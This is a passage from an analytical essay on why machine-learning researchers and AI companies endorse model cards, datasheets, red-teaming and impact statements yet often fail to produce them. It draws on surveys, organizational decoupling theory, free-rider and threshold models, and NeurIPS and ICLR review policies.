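Ferguson and colleagues found a situation close to Department B's. Social scientists underestimated how many people in their discipline had posted data or code and how many supported doing so. About 52% said they had posted data or code at least once, and the average guess was lower in every discipline.

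If 88% of a field supports posting data and people guess 65%, they underestimate the majority but still recognize that there is one, so this isn't necessarily pluralistic ignorance. About half the sample came from authors in the most-cited journals, who may share more than their colleagues elsewhere, so their guesses about the whole discipline could have been more accurate than they look.

### Could expectations explain missing documentation?

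Applied to machine learning, the explanation goes:

1. Researchers believe that they should document their models.
2. They also believe that most of their colleagues don't.
3. They will do it themselves only if they believe that enough colleagues do and expect it of them.
4. Therefore, many researchers who endorse documentation don't practice it.

Surveys in machine learning directly support only one of the three premises, that researchers endorse these practices. That support is patchy, and the surveys of AI experts cover red-teaming and code sharing better than model cards. The evidence for the other two premises, that researchers expect little of their colleagues and that they act on those expectations, comes mostly from other sciences and from laboratory experiments.

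The low expectations are plausible. In *Transparency in conducting and reporting research*, a survey of authors, reviewers and editors across disciplines, only 19% thought that sharing raw data was prevalent in their field, and 32% thought that reporting the limitations of one's own study was. Machine learning researchers with similarly low expectations would mostly be right about model cards, since most have no limitations section, but wrong about code, since most papers with experiments now offer it.

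An engineer can read a competitor's model card but can't see whether the competitor ran a red team. Engineers' beliefs about how much red-teaming their competitors do must depend partly on rumour and press releases, so they can easily overestimate or underestimate it.

The premise that researchers would behave differently if their colleagues did is the most important and the hardest to test. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* suggests that people might copy a poor practice either because everyone else follows it or because they assume that a common practice must be the right way to do science. A doctoral student who has only seen model cards with a name and a licence may sincerely think that this is what a model card is. But the paper presents both explanations as possibilities, and describes conformity as understudied in efforts to reform science.

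Experiments on the general public give the idea some support. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide money with a stranger after learning what others had done or thought right. When the two messages conflicted, what others had done influenced people more. Wicherts describes experiments in which participants rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. Participants were more inclined to lie a little when they felt others would too. Wicherts adds that nobody had yet repeated this research with scientists analysing data.

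The clearest sign of conditional behaviour in machine learning is that some companies now make their pledges to pause dangerous work depend on what their competitors do. But these companies may simply fear losing customers, regardless of what their peers think they ought to do. Researchers face similar pressure. In *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships*, Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007) report that 51 scientists in focus groups blamed competition for a decline in open sharing. A researcher who withholds code because a rival might use it first would behave just like one who is waiting for others to follow the norm.

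The simplest version of the argument, in which everyone waits for most of their colleagues to start, cannot explain how code sharing became common. Some researchers must have shared code regardless of what others did, or needed only a few colleagues to go first, as threshold models of adoption assume.

### Written promises to share data

Expectations of colleagues are also unnecessary to explain some failures. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) examined more than 3,500 papers that 333 open access journals had published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had stated in writing that they were willing to share their data on request. Gabelica's team then asked for it. The Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?* quotes the result:

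- 1,792 papers promised data on request.
- 254 authors (14%) replied.
- 123 (6.8%) provided the data.

This measures the gap much better than most surveys can. It compares a promise about a particular dataset with what the same people then did, and anybody could send an email to check whether they kept it.

The promise to share data "on request" may have been a weak endorsement of sharing. Journals often require a statement about data, and this one is easy to write when nobody is likely to ask. Some authors may never have thought about what they would do if someone did.

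The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) lists several reasons authors didn't share their data: some lacked consent or ethical approval, some had moved to another project or institution, and some had misplaced the data. None of these reasons depends on what colleagues do, so they would apply even if everyone else in the field shared their data. The remedy is to deposit the data in a public archive at publication, while the authors still have it and know whether they are allowed to release it.

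But 1,538 authors did not reply, so nobody knows their reasons. Some may have missed the email. Others may have assumed that ignoring such requests was normal, as Bicchieri's account would predict. The Meta-Research Center's writers, whose requests for data had also failed, joked that they felt better about being ignored once they knew it was standard in the field. Authors who had ignored a request could find the figure reassuring too.

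If researchers follow one another's example, publicizing low compliance could backfire. An audit that finds very few safety-risk assessments may embarrass some developers into writing one, but the rest learn from it that hardly anyone does. Auditors shouldn't hide such results, but they could also report where a practice has become common or how quickly it is spreading.

Hugging Face could test whether developers write more model cards when they learn how common the cards are. It could ask people uploading a model to guess how many of the 500 most-downloaded models have a card. It would then tell a randomly chosen half that the answer is 498 and show the other half a message of the same length about what a card is for. If, among people who guessed too low, those told the true figure wrote more cards than those who weren't, that would be direct evidence from machine learning that expectations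 affect practice. The same message wouldn't work for sections on ethics or limitations until more developers wrote them.

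## Policies that organizations adopt without changing the work

Low expectations of colleagues may explain why a researcher uploads a model with an empty card, but they explain less about a large company, where official policy may require the card and a manager could insist on it. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organizations adopt policies that hardly affect what their staff do.

### Why organizations keep policy and work apart

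Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a classic explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies develop shared ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a safety program or a personnel department. People take these structures for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that they work.
2. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy. This makes it easier to attract money and support, and to answer accusations of negligence.
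3. The structures often obstruct daily work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders expect incompatible things.
4. The organization therefore keeps the structures but lets its staff work as they find practical, and avoids checking closely whether the two match.

Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. Their examples included hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. An organization could instead reject the expected structure, but it would lose support. It could also admit that the structure doesn't fit the work, or promise to reform, but either would discredit the structure it already has.

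If an AI company announces that every model will have a full model card, it gains credibility immediately, but the work of writing the cards comes later, each time a team is trying to finish a model. The policy continues to look successful as long as managers don't inspect the cards, because inspecting every card would create a record of the company's failures.

An organization can adopt a policy without changing its work even when nobody lies. An executive may believe the policy works because nobody has reported a problem, a manager may trust the team, and an engineer may assume that the legal department wrote the section on risks. Meyer and Rowan thought that such confidence was "in no way fraudulent" and that it could even help people do their best work. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often share it, and they also tend to accept credentials without checking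 what they represent.

The theory predicts more decoupling where results are hard to judge. For example, it is harder for a customer to judge how well a school taught its graduates than to inspect a car. A customer can test a model's coding ability in an afternoon, but would struggle to find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon. This could explain why model cards cover performance better than risks, although developers may also emphasize performance because it attracts customers. The theory fits less well with Anthropic's long system cards, because a company trying to avoid inspection would be unlikely to publish the bad results that Simula's reviewers used to criticize it.

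### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy without carrying it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its stated purpose.

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people on four teams at a large technology company. The interviews include small examples of both kinds of decoupling. One team had a notebook meant to be a shared record of its datasets, but its members didn't use it consistently, which is policy–practice decoupling. Another team maintained a wiki about its data. One member wanted documentation to prevent interruptions, but reported that most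 people glanced at the wiki and then booked a meeting to ask their questions. This is means–ends decoupling with respect to preventing interruptions, though team members did use the wiki to look things up.

Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling. When outsiders demand transparency, an organization that ignores its own policies appears to be failing morally, so it has more reason to carry them out. But it may have no good way to measure whether they work. Bromley and Powell expected such organizations to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. An AI company might respond to one scandal with a new section in its model card and to the next with a review board, without learning whether either prevented any harm.

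An audit that counts completed sections can detect policy–practice decoupling, where developers don't follow a documentation policy, but it will usually miss cases where they follow the policy without achieving its purpose. The audit could even turn the first problem into the second if developers respond by putting a stock sentence under every "Limitations" heading.

### What happens when ethics workers raise problems

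*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees said that their colleagues generally liked the idea of ethical AI, but that conflict arose when acting on it might delay a product.

Product managers controlled much of the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a major change could mean missing the launch. The ethics staff who were interviewed had better experiences when teams involved them at the design stage.

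They also had trouble competing with the numbers companies used to judge their teams, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a product unrestrained would cost more money than restraining it, and never saw evidence that strong. Other interviewees offered engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups. The engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

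Frequent reorganizations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics workers who couldn't order changes relied on knowing whom to persuade, and a reorganization could break up their relationships with those people.

Speaking up therefore depended on people willing to risk their careers. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work quit because he expected to find a serious problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalized backgrounds faced greater risks, and one said these people were often the most invested in the work.

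Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics field, who said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to or after a launch. Academics had publicly criticized his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting the company, but he may also have been sincere, because he had never consulted its fairness team and so had missed an obvious chance to hear about problems.

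These accounts come mainly from ethics workers, who may underestimate the practical problems that product teams face. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large companies whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one did. The problems are not universal, since a few interviewees described a more formal system in which a compulsory assessment at the start of a project could send the project to a committee for approval.

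*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that both kinds of decoupling help explain why responsible AI policies fail. Practitioners can advance or hinder these policies. Another review, *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), includes organizational culture and the power to act among four common barriers. These reviews make it less likely that Ali and colleagues happened to find a few unusually bad employers. But much of this evidence comes from interviews, which are better at showing how decoupling happens than how often.

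### What stops practitioners from documenting their work

Writing a datasheet rarely threatens a launch the way a serious ethical objection does, yet Heger and colleagues found that even willing people did it poorly. The researchers gave participants a form with 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* and asked them to describe a dataset they had recently worked with. Only one of the 11 distinct datasheets they analysed was consistently detailed.

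The exercise was not a fair test of datasheets, and its results are more useful for showing where people get stuck. Gebru and colleagues had recommended adapting the questions to the situation and answering them during the work, but these participants received the whole list afterward. Ten of the 14 also chose continually changing datasets, which the questions didn't suit.

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners from large technology companies, smaller AI companies and consulting firms. All worked on documentation in some way, so they probably valued it more than most engineers do. They described many of the same obstacles.

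One obstacle was that nobody was clearly responsible for completing the datasheet. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study didn't know whether finding a missing answer was part of the job. Several left questions blank when they didn't know the answer, and only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. People who prepared data for models often didn't know how others had collected it, while people closer to the collection had trouble with questions about labelling, so a complete datasheet would have needed both groups.

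Time was another obstacle, because managers and clients often set none aside for documentation, and it did little for an engineer's performance review. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant told Heger and colleagues. Yet the person who wrote the one detailed datasheet estimated that answering the questions took only an hour or two. Several more hours went on recording where the company already kept the information, a step the researchers had requested for their study. Someone who already knows a dataset well may therefore need only an afternoon that nobody has scheduled, though tracking down facts from several other teams could take much longer.

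Writers also didn't know who would read the document. Most of Heger and colleagues' participants wrote for themselves or their team and left specialist terms unexplained. Chang and Custis's interviewees worried that a long document would go unread and a short one would omit important limitations. Engineers found it particularly hard to explain a model to people with no background in machine learning.

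Finally, organizations lost knowledge when people moved on. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees described a model that had changed many times within a few months and whose owner had then left. Documentation could have preserved what the owner knew, but the company wanted it only after the best person to write it had left.

Some organizations required documentation before a launch review, listed it among a project's deliverables or assigned it as a regular task. Some practitioners kept rough notes during development and tidied them up later. Chang and Custis report these practices as practitioners' recommendations and did not test them, but the practices directly address the obstacles to documentation. Bhat and colleagues' small DocML experiment gives some support to a related idea, putting documentation inside the tools developers already use.

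### Telling inability from insincerity

An engineer who gets no time to write a model card may be unable to follow a policy that the company could easily follow. Interviews with engineers therefore reveal little about whether the company couldn't follow its policy or never meant to.

Some evidence could distinguish the two explanations at the level of the company:

| Evidence | Suggests inability | Suggests insincerity |
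|---|---|---|
| A team gets time and a named owner for the card | The card improves | Managers tell the team to leave out what it has found |
| Missing information | Includes facts that would flatter the company | Consists mainly of bad results that the company already has |
| A card is unfinished on launch day | Managers sometimes delay the launch | Managers always waive the rule |
| Someone reports that staff ignore the policy | Leaders try to fix it or admit the failure | Leaders continue to claim full compliance |

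No single row is conclusive. A company might waive the rule for an urgent security repair, or withhold a bad result because it would help attackers. A pattern across several launches would be more convincing.

An experiment could also test whether teams leave model cards incomplete because they lack time and a clear owner. Suppose a company has 40 teams preparing models. It randomly chooses 20 and gives each a named owner for the card and two extra working days. If 16 of those teams produce complete cards, compared with six of the other 20, lack of time and ownership was a large part of the problem.

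Leaders who saw that result would also know that two days and a named owner are usually enough. If they still advertised the policy but refused to provide the time and the owner, they could no longer claim that they were unable to follow it.

Many companies may fall between these explanations. Their staff and leaders are sincere, but the staff are overworked, the leaders are uninformed, and nobody has asked whether the policy is working. In that case, accusing people of hypocrisy may only make them defensive. Requiring someone to report the number of missing cards to the leaders would be more useful, because the leaders would then know about the problem.

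### Does documentation help when people write it?

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed AI documentation and identified four ways it could improve how organizations manage AI: informing people who use a model, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection and making development more careful. But they found little evidence that directly linked documentation to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposed forms of documentation came with empirical evidence about their use. For most of the others, someone had only completed an example, which doesn't show that the documentation helps anyone.

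In a 2021 study, one of the more direct tests of how datasheets affect their readers, Karen Boyd gave data scientists and machine learning engineers a dataset and a hypothetical use for it, and asked them to think aloud. Some also received a datasheet. According to Heger and colleagues' summary, those participants mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

Winecoff and Bogen add, however, that participants without a datasheet often recognized similar problems once the researcher prompted them. Participants in both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. Boyd had written the datasheet for the study, so it was probably better than the hurried ones that Heger and colleagues received. The study is good evidence that a careful datasheet can draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't show that an ordinary one leads to a safer product.

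Non-specialists may need more help understanding a model. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, many non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks couldn't identify its basic purpose. Other studies found that people understood models better when they could try them or explore the documentation interactively, though poorly organized interactive documents could overwhelm readers. A hospital manager might learn more from testing a speech recognition model on ten local recordings than from reading a table of error rates.

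Readers who skim a document and then ask questions may still benefit from it. User experience designers often preferred talking to data scientists, and Winecoff and Bogen suggest that even brief documentation can help people ask better questions. But this works only if the author is available, and someone who downloads a model from another company may have nobody to ask.

Readers may also notice a problem but lack the power to act. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of data labelling in which practitioners recognized that racial identity was complicated, but the organization still made them use mutually exclusive categories because of business demands. In a more encouraging study, members of Wikipedia communities used a toolkit to document models and discuss trade-offs together. They made better-informed decisions about designing and deploying the models, though the discussion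 may have helped more than the documents.

Readers may want different things from a model card than its designers hoped to provide. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, found that the most important documentation features helped people understand a model, try it, trace its origins and cite it. The main analysis didn't measure whether cards discussed limitations. A keyword check found content about intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but nobody knows whether that content attracted users or changed what they did.

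Bad documentation can be worse than none, because a customer reassured by inaccurate claims might skip a test they would otherwise have run. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners under time pressure sometimes reuse text that describes another system, and that some public documents give the wrong licence. Chae and colleagues cite research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got when they deployed the models.

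### Is it sensible to skip a useless form?

Given this evidence, an engineer might reasonably argue that skipping the card is the responsible choice, because if nobody will read it, the two hours it takes would be better spent testing the model.

Engineers are sometimes right to skip a datasheet. If one takes two hours to write and saves each reader 15 minutes of asking around, it takes eight readers to make up the time, so a temporary dataset with one user probably doesn't need one. A participant in Heger and colleagues' study called the number of questions "mind-boggling", and several wanted the form to hide those that didn't apply. People who face many irrelevant questions can also get into the habit of answering all of them carelessly.

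But the person filling in the form is often a poor judge of whether it is useful. Heger and colleagues' participants mostly considered their own needs, yet they wanted more information about the stages of work that other people handled. If each person saved time by writing less, everyone would spend more time looking for what the others had left out. One team began writing its own datasheets because it had been forced to treat a useful dataset as worthless when nobody had recorded where the data came from.

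The calculation also leaves out the benefit to people who never read the document. A datasheet that stops one hospital from using unsuitable data could be worth far more than the reading time it saves. Many participants struggled with the questions meant to prevent such mistakes or doubted their value. Asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five participants gave some version of "no". If writers alone decided which questions to drop, they might remove the warnings and keep the technical details.

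A company could find out which questions are useful by asking readers to record which answers affected their decisions. It could shorten the form for temporary datasets and keep the full version for data that other teams or customers will use. Questions whose answers rarely affect decisions might still be worth keeping if they could prevent serious harm.

If the company concludes that a question wastes time, it can remove the question from its policy and tell people. Quietly letting staff skip the question is worse, because customers who have read the policy may rely on a check that nobody made.

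## Costs, rewards and the spread or decline of a norm

A company that quietly lets its staff skip a safety question saves time, while its customers bear the risk. The same thing can happen across a whole industry, even if every developer is sincere, well organized and right about what its rivals do. The argument is:

1. A developer pays for its own documentation, testing and publication.
2. Much of the benefit goes to customers, rivals and the public.
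3. Hardly anyone punishes a developer that leaves these things out.
4. Developers therefore disclose less than they would like the industry as a whole to disclose.

How much this explains depends on the size of the costs and rewards, which researchers have rarely measured.

### What disclosure costs and earns

| Cost or reward | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: staff time | About 40 minutes for each card in Liang and colleagues' experiment; an hour or two for the one detailed datasheet in Heger and colleagues' study | The time that new tests would take |
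| Cost: delay | Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues about conflicts over launch dates | How long launches slip, and what that costs |
| Cost: legal exposure | Participants in GovAI's workshop mentioned fears that a record of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit | How often such records do harm in court |
| Cost: help to rivals | Scientists in focus groups blamed competition for a decline in sharing | What a rival gains from a particular disclosure |
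| Reward: sales | New cards went with 29.0% more downloads in one batch of models and had no clear effect in another | Whether downloads bring in money |
| Reward: trust and reputation | Companies disclosed more after seeing their initial transparency scores | Whether customers noticed |

Figures are available only for staff time and downloads. Much of the other evidence is about people's fears, which may be reasonable. ICML, for example, tells authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in an impact statement, a short discussion of how the work might affect society. A copyright owner might use that disclosure in court, and authors can avoid this risk by leaving it out, at least until someone asks about the data.

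The rewards look weak for the largest developers, several of which have many customers despite middling transparency scores. They may be stronger for a company like IBM, which sells mainly to businesses.

### Ten developers decide whether to publish

Suppose ten developers each decide whether to publish a safety report. Publishing costs a developer 10 and earns it a private reward of 3, perhaps from customers who prefer a documented model. Each report also gives each of the ten developers a benefit of 2, because they can learn from the tests and the industry is less likely to suffer a scandal.

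If *k* of the other nine publish, a developer that also publishes receives

2(*k* + 1) + 3 − 10 = 2*k* − 5

while a developer that doesn't publish receives 2*k*.

| Other developers that publish | Result of publishing | Result of not publishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 |
| Four | 3 | 8 |
| All nine | 13 | 18 |

Everyone is better off with ten reports (13 each) than with none (0 each). But each developer saves 5 by not publishing, no matter how many others publish. A developer who doesn't publish still benefits from other developers' reports, which economists call free riding.

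A penalty can remove the temptation. If somebody detects an omission with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *s*, the expected penalty is *p* times *s*. It closes the gap only if

*p*·*s* ≥ 5

If a penalty of 5 is enough to deter an omission that is certain to be detected, the penalty has to be 50 when an inspector catches only one omission in ten. The penalty can be a fine, lost customers or a rejected paper. Anyone can see that a model card is missing, so the probability of detection, *p*, is close to 1, but the penalty, *s*, is close to zero. A made-up red-teaming exercise is much harder to detect, so even a large penalty might not deter a company from reporting one.

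A few developers could also make an agreement that needs no outside penalty. Suppose four of them each promise to publish as long as the other three do. Each receives 4 × 2 + 3 − 10 = 1. A member that leaves ends the agreement and goes back to 0, so all four have a reason to stay. The other six each receive 8 without publishing, and any one of them that joined would receive only 3. Conditional promises can therefore support a small agreement, but they don't make it grow. They also work only if the members can see whether the others have kept their word.

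### When software writes the card

Another way to close the gap is to make documentation less work to publish. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes two tools that use a language model to prepare model cards. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under standard headings. MCGenie writes a new card from the files in a model's repository and any associated paper.

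The team tested both tools on 48 models from Hugging Face. MCTidy worked well, losing 4.5% of the original information in the median card and misplacing material in only 1.9% of sections. MCGenie wrote 26 entirely correct cards (54%), and the median card among the rest had one inaccurate section. The errors came mainly from speculation and from citations that didn't match the text. MCGenie also matched the human-written cards less closely in sections that require judgment, such as caveats and recommendations.

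These results probably overstate how well the method works. Toma and colleagues started with 1,000 popular models and kept only those whose cards had at least 1,000 words of description, with one model from each organization. That was a sensible way to find good cards for comparison, but the most useful input was the model's paper, and a developer who left a card blank may not have written a paper either. Technical files such as the model's configuration made little difference.

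MCGenie can therefore save a developer from writing down what somebody has already found out, but it can't produce new findings about how the model behaves. It could probably have written a decent summary of Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector from the paper, but it could not have reported that the detector made more errors on older men if nobody had run the experiment.

In the ten-developer example, suppose the cost of 10 consists of 3 for writing, 5 for testing and 2 for legal exposure and help to rivals. If writing were free, a developer would save 2 rather than 5 by not publishing. It would still have a reason not to publish, but a smaller penalty would be enough to change that. If the developer has already run the tests for its own purposes, publishing costs only another 5 (3 + 2), which equals what it gets from its own report. Removing the writing cost would then make publishing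 worthwhile. Automatic cards are thus most promising for companies that test their models but don't write up the results.

Tools that write model cards could also make the gap between endorsement and practice harder to see. A developer that has run no safety tests can now produce a fluent card in minutes and perhaps still get some of the reward. Customers may then trust cards less, which would reduce the reward for developers that did the work. Automation would also remove the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt. MCTidy's instructions do require the words "Not available" in any section for which the original card has no information, so readers can at least see what is missing.

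### Free riding and going first

In the ten-developer example, a developer saves the same amount by staying silent whether none or all of its rivals publish. Navaie describes a somewhat different problem, the "first-mover disadvantage". If only one laboratory adopts strict research standards, it has to pay for documentation, outside verification and reviews of dangerous information, while its competitors can move faster and gain an advantage in funding, hiring and market position.

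Suppose instead that publishing costs a developer 10 if it publishes alone, and 1 less for each rival that also publishes, because those rivals suffer the same delay. The developer still gets 5 from its own report, so it loses by publishing if fewer than five rivals do, breaks even at five and gains at six or more. No developer then has a reason to publish first, but all ten have a reason to continue once they are all publishing.

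If developers hold back only because they are afraid of going first, they could solve the problem by agreeing on a common date. If they are purely free riding, each would have a reason to drop out the day after. A company that makes its pledge conditional on competitors could have either motive. One way to tell would be to watch what it does when all its main rivals publish. A company that was only afraid of going first should join in, while a free rider should keep saving the money.

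Navaie proposes three ways to change the incentives, each of which alters a different number in the example.

- **Conferences** could require evidence, such as a report from an outside team that tried to disprove the claim, before accepting an important safety paper. Rejection is a penalty.
- **Funders** could set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets to pay for outside verification, which reduces the developer's cost.
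- **Regulators and government buyers** could prefer suppliers that follow the standards, which increases the private reward.

Nobody has tried the proposal, which is supported by argument and by analogies such as reporting standards for clinical trials. Navaie recognizes that extra paperwork could favour rich laboratories, and suggests grants and free computing time for smaller groups. Even with that support, the proposal would not entirely remove the disadvantage for a company that competes only on capability.

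### Why one developer can make the difference

Both examples treat the ten developers as identical, but some would publish even if nobody else did, and others would wait until almost everyone had. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then acts too.

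Suppose each of the ten developers needs a different number of others to publish first, from 0 to 9. The developer with threshold 0 publishes. That is enough for the developer with threshold 1 to publish, and those two are enough for the developer with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten have published.

If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first developer would still publish, but no one else would, because all the others would be waiting for at least two developers to publish first. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

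An auditor who found ten publishers in one group and only one in the other might conclude that the second group didn't care about safety. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference. In his original example, 100 people stand in a square, and a similar change to one person's threshold makes the difference between all 100 rioting and one person breaking a window. Newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost the same. A group can even favour an action on average and still not take it.

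The same ten developers can also abandon the norm, if we extend Granovetter's simple version, in which nobody can quit. Suppose all ten are publishing and the one with threshold 0 goes out of business. Nine remain, and each sees eight others publishing. That is too few for the developer with threshold 9, which stops. The remaining eight now see seven others each, so the developer with threshold 8 stops too, and so on until nobody publishes.

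The damage depends on who leaves.

| Threshold of the developer that leaves | Developers still publishing at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 |

The most committed developers therefore still matter long after they have persuaded the others to join. In the group where only one developer published, a common starting date would get all ten publishing, because each would see nine others doing so.

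Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI developers, and small changes in them matter so much that even careful estimates might give bad predictions. The threshold model is more useful as a warning against inferring people's opinions from their behaviour.

### The NeurIPS broader-impact statement

NeurIPS is an unusually well-documented case of a conference imposing a norm and then relaxing it. In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists discuss the good and bad social consequences of their work as part of peer review. NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea in 2020 by requiring a "broader impact" section in every paper.

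Leaving out the statement was much riskier than writing a poor one. A missing statement was easy to spot, and although about 9% of submissions lacked one, every accepted paper had to include it in the final version. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Confusingly, the call for papers also warned that NeurIPS might reject papers on ethical grounds. The incentive explanation predicts that nearly every published paper would have a statement and that many statements would be thin.

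In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 ethics statements from NeurIPS papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". This word count is a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without calling it positive, but Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found that some listed only benefits.

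In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS, the great majority had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one, though 16% had sought outside help. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which credited particular authors with the analysis of fairness and threats. So the requirement gave people who cared about the subject a place to write about it. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process in many ways encouraged minimal effort, but they also blame sparse guidance and caution against judging the idea by its first year.

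### What happened when the section became optional

The NeurIPS 2021 organizers replaced the compulsory section with a question in a longer checklist about responsible research. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, and answering "no" was not a ground for rejection. The discussion counted towards the page limit, but NeurIPS added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for the discussion.

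Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact".

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Separate section required | Checklist question; discussion encouraged |
| Impacts to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative |
| Counts towards the page limit | No | Yes |
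| Papers with a discussion | 90% | 32.9% |
| Median length | 136 words | 113 words in the main text |

A keyword search can miss discussions that use other words. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions. But that sample is small, and by the Wilson method that Navaie used for the ten alignment papers, up to 24% of the 1,566 could have contained one. That share would raise the 2021 figure to about 49%, still 41 points lower than in 2020.

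Authors had therefore written many of the 2020 statements because they were required to, not out of conviction. But the drop doesn't show how many authors thought the exercise worthless. Some papers had only benefits to report, which the new question didn't cover, and a paragraph on risks now took space from the experiments. Authors may also have written less because they expected others to write less.

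The remaining discussions were often thin. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them and found that 36% discussed positive impacts, even though NeurIPS had asked for negative ones. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and another 2.2% had put one into effect. Many authors placed the responsibility on the people who would use the method, the wider subfield or future researchers.

The same checklist strengthened another norm. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, a 2023 study, looked at NeurIPS papers that had used crowdworkers. The share that disclosed how much the workers earned rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, when the checklist asked about pay. The checklist also asked about review by an ethics board, but those disclosures hardly increased. A team can report pay, like computer hardware, in a sentence, but if it never sought ethical review, it can't fix that by the submission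 deadline.

### Wider adoption, thinner statements

Other conferences copied NeurIPS even as it relaxed its rule. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss social consequences. ICML (2023) based its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language processing conferences, largely did the same.

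ICML (2025) went further and required an impact statement in every paper, but it also supplied a stock sentence to the effect that the work has many possible consequences, none of which needs highlighting. Researchers may copy it word for word if their paper has only familiar implications. ICML warns them that the sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review, which is a small deterrent. A count of impact statements would therefore show nearly full compliance, whether or not researchers had thought about the consequences of their work.

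At NeurIPS, the checklist question once again covers both positive and negative impacts. The 2024 guidelines, which Goldberg and colleagues reproduce, let authors answer "no" or "not applicable" as long as they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper with the checklist attached, answers "no". It explains in two sentences that the introduction mentions a benefit and that the paper does not address negative impacts, but it doesn't give a reason for the omission. The justification in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) describes the paper's analysis but doesn't mention society. These papers show that an author can fill in the form by writing very little, but two papers can't show how common this is, and a statistical method may have few foreseeable harms.

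### Promises that expire with the review

Conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns, which gives authors a more immediate reason to respond. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied what authors do once that reason disappears. It found 2,498 flagged submissions to ICLR and traced 446 that their authors had resubmitted after a rejection or withdrawal.

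| Change related to the ethical concern | Resubmissions |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly in the wording | 153 (34%) |
| In the methods, the procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

The changes in the last row included removing information that identified people and adding safety tests. The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. The incentive explanation predicts this, because the next conference's reviewers probably wouldn't know about the earlier flag.

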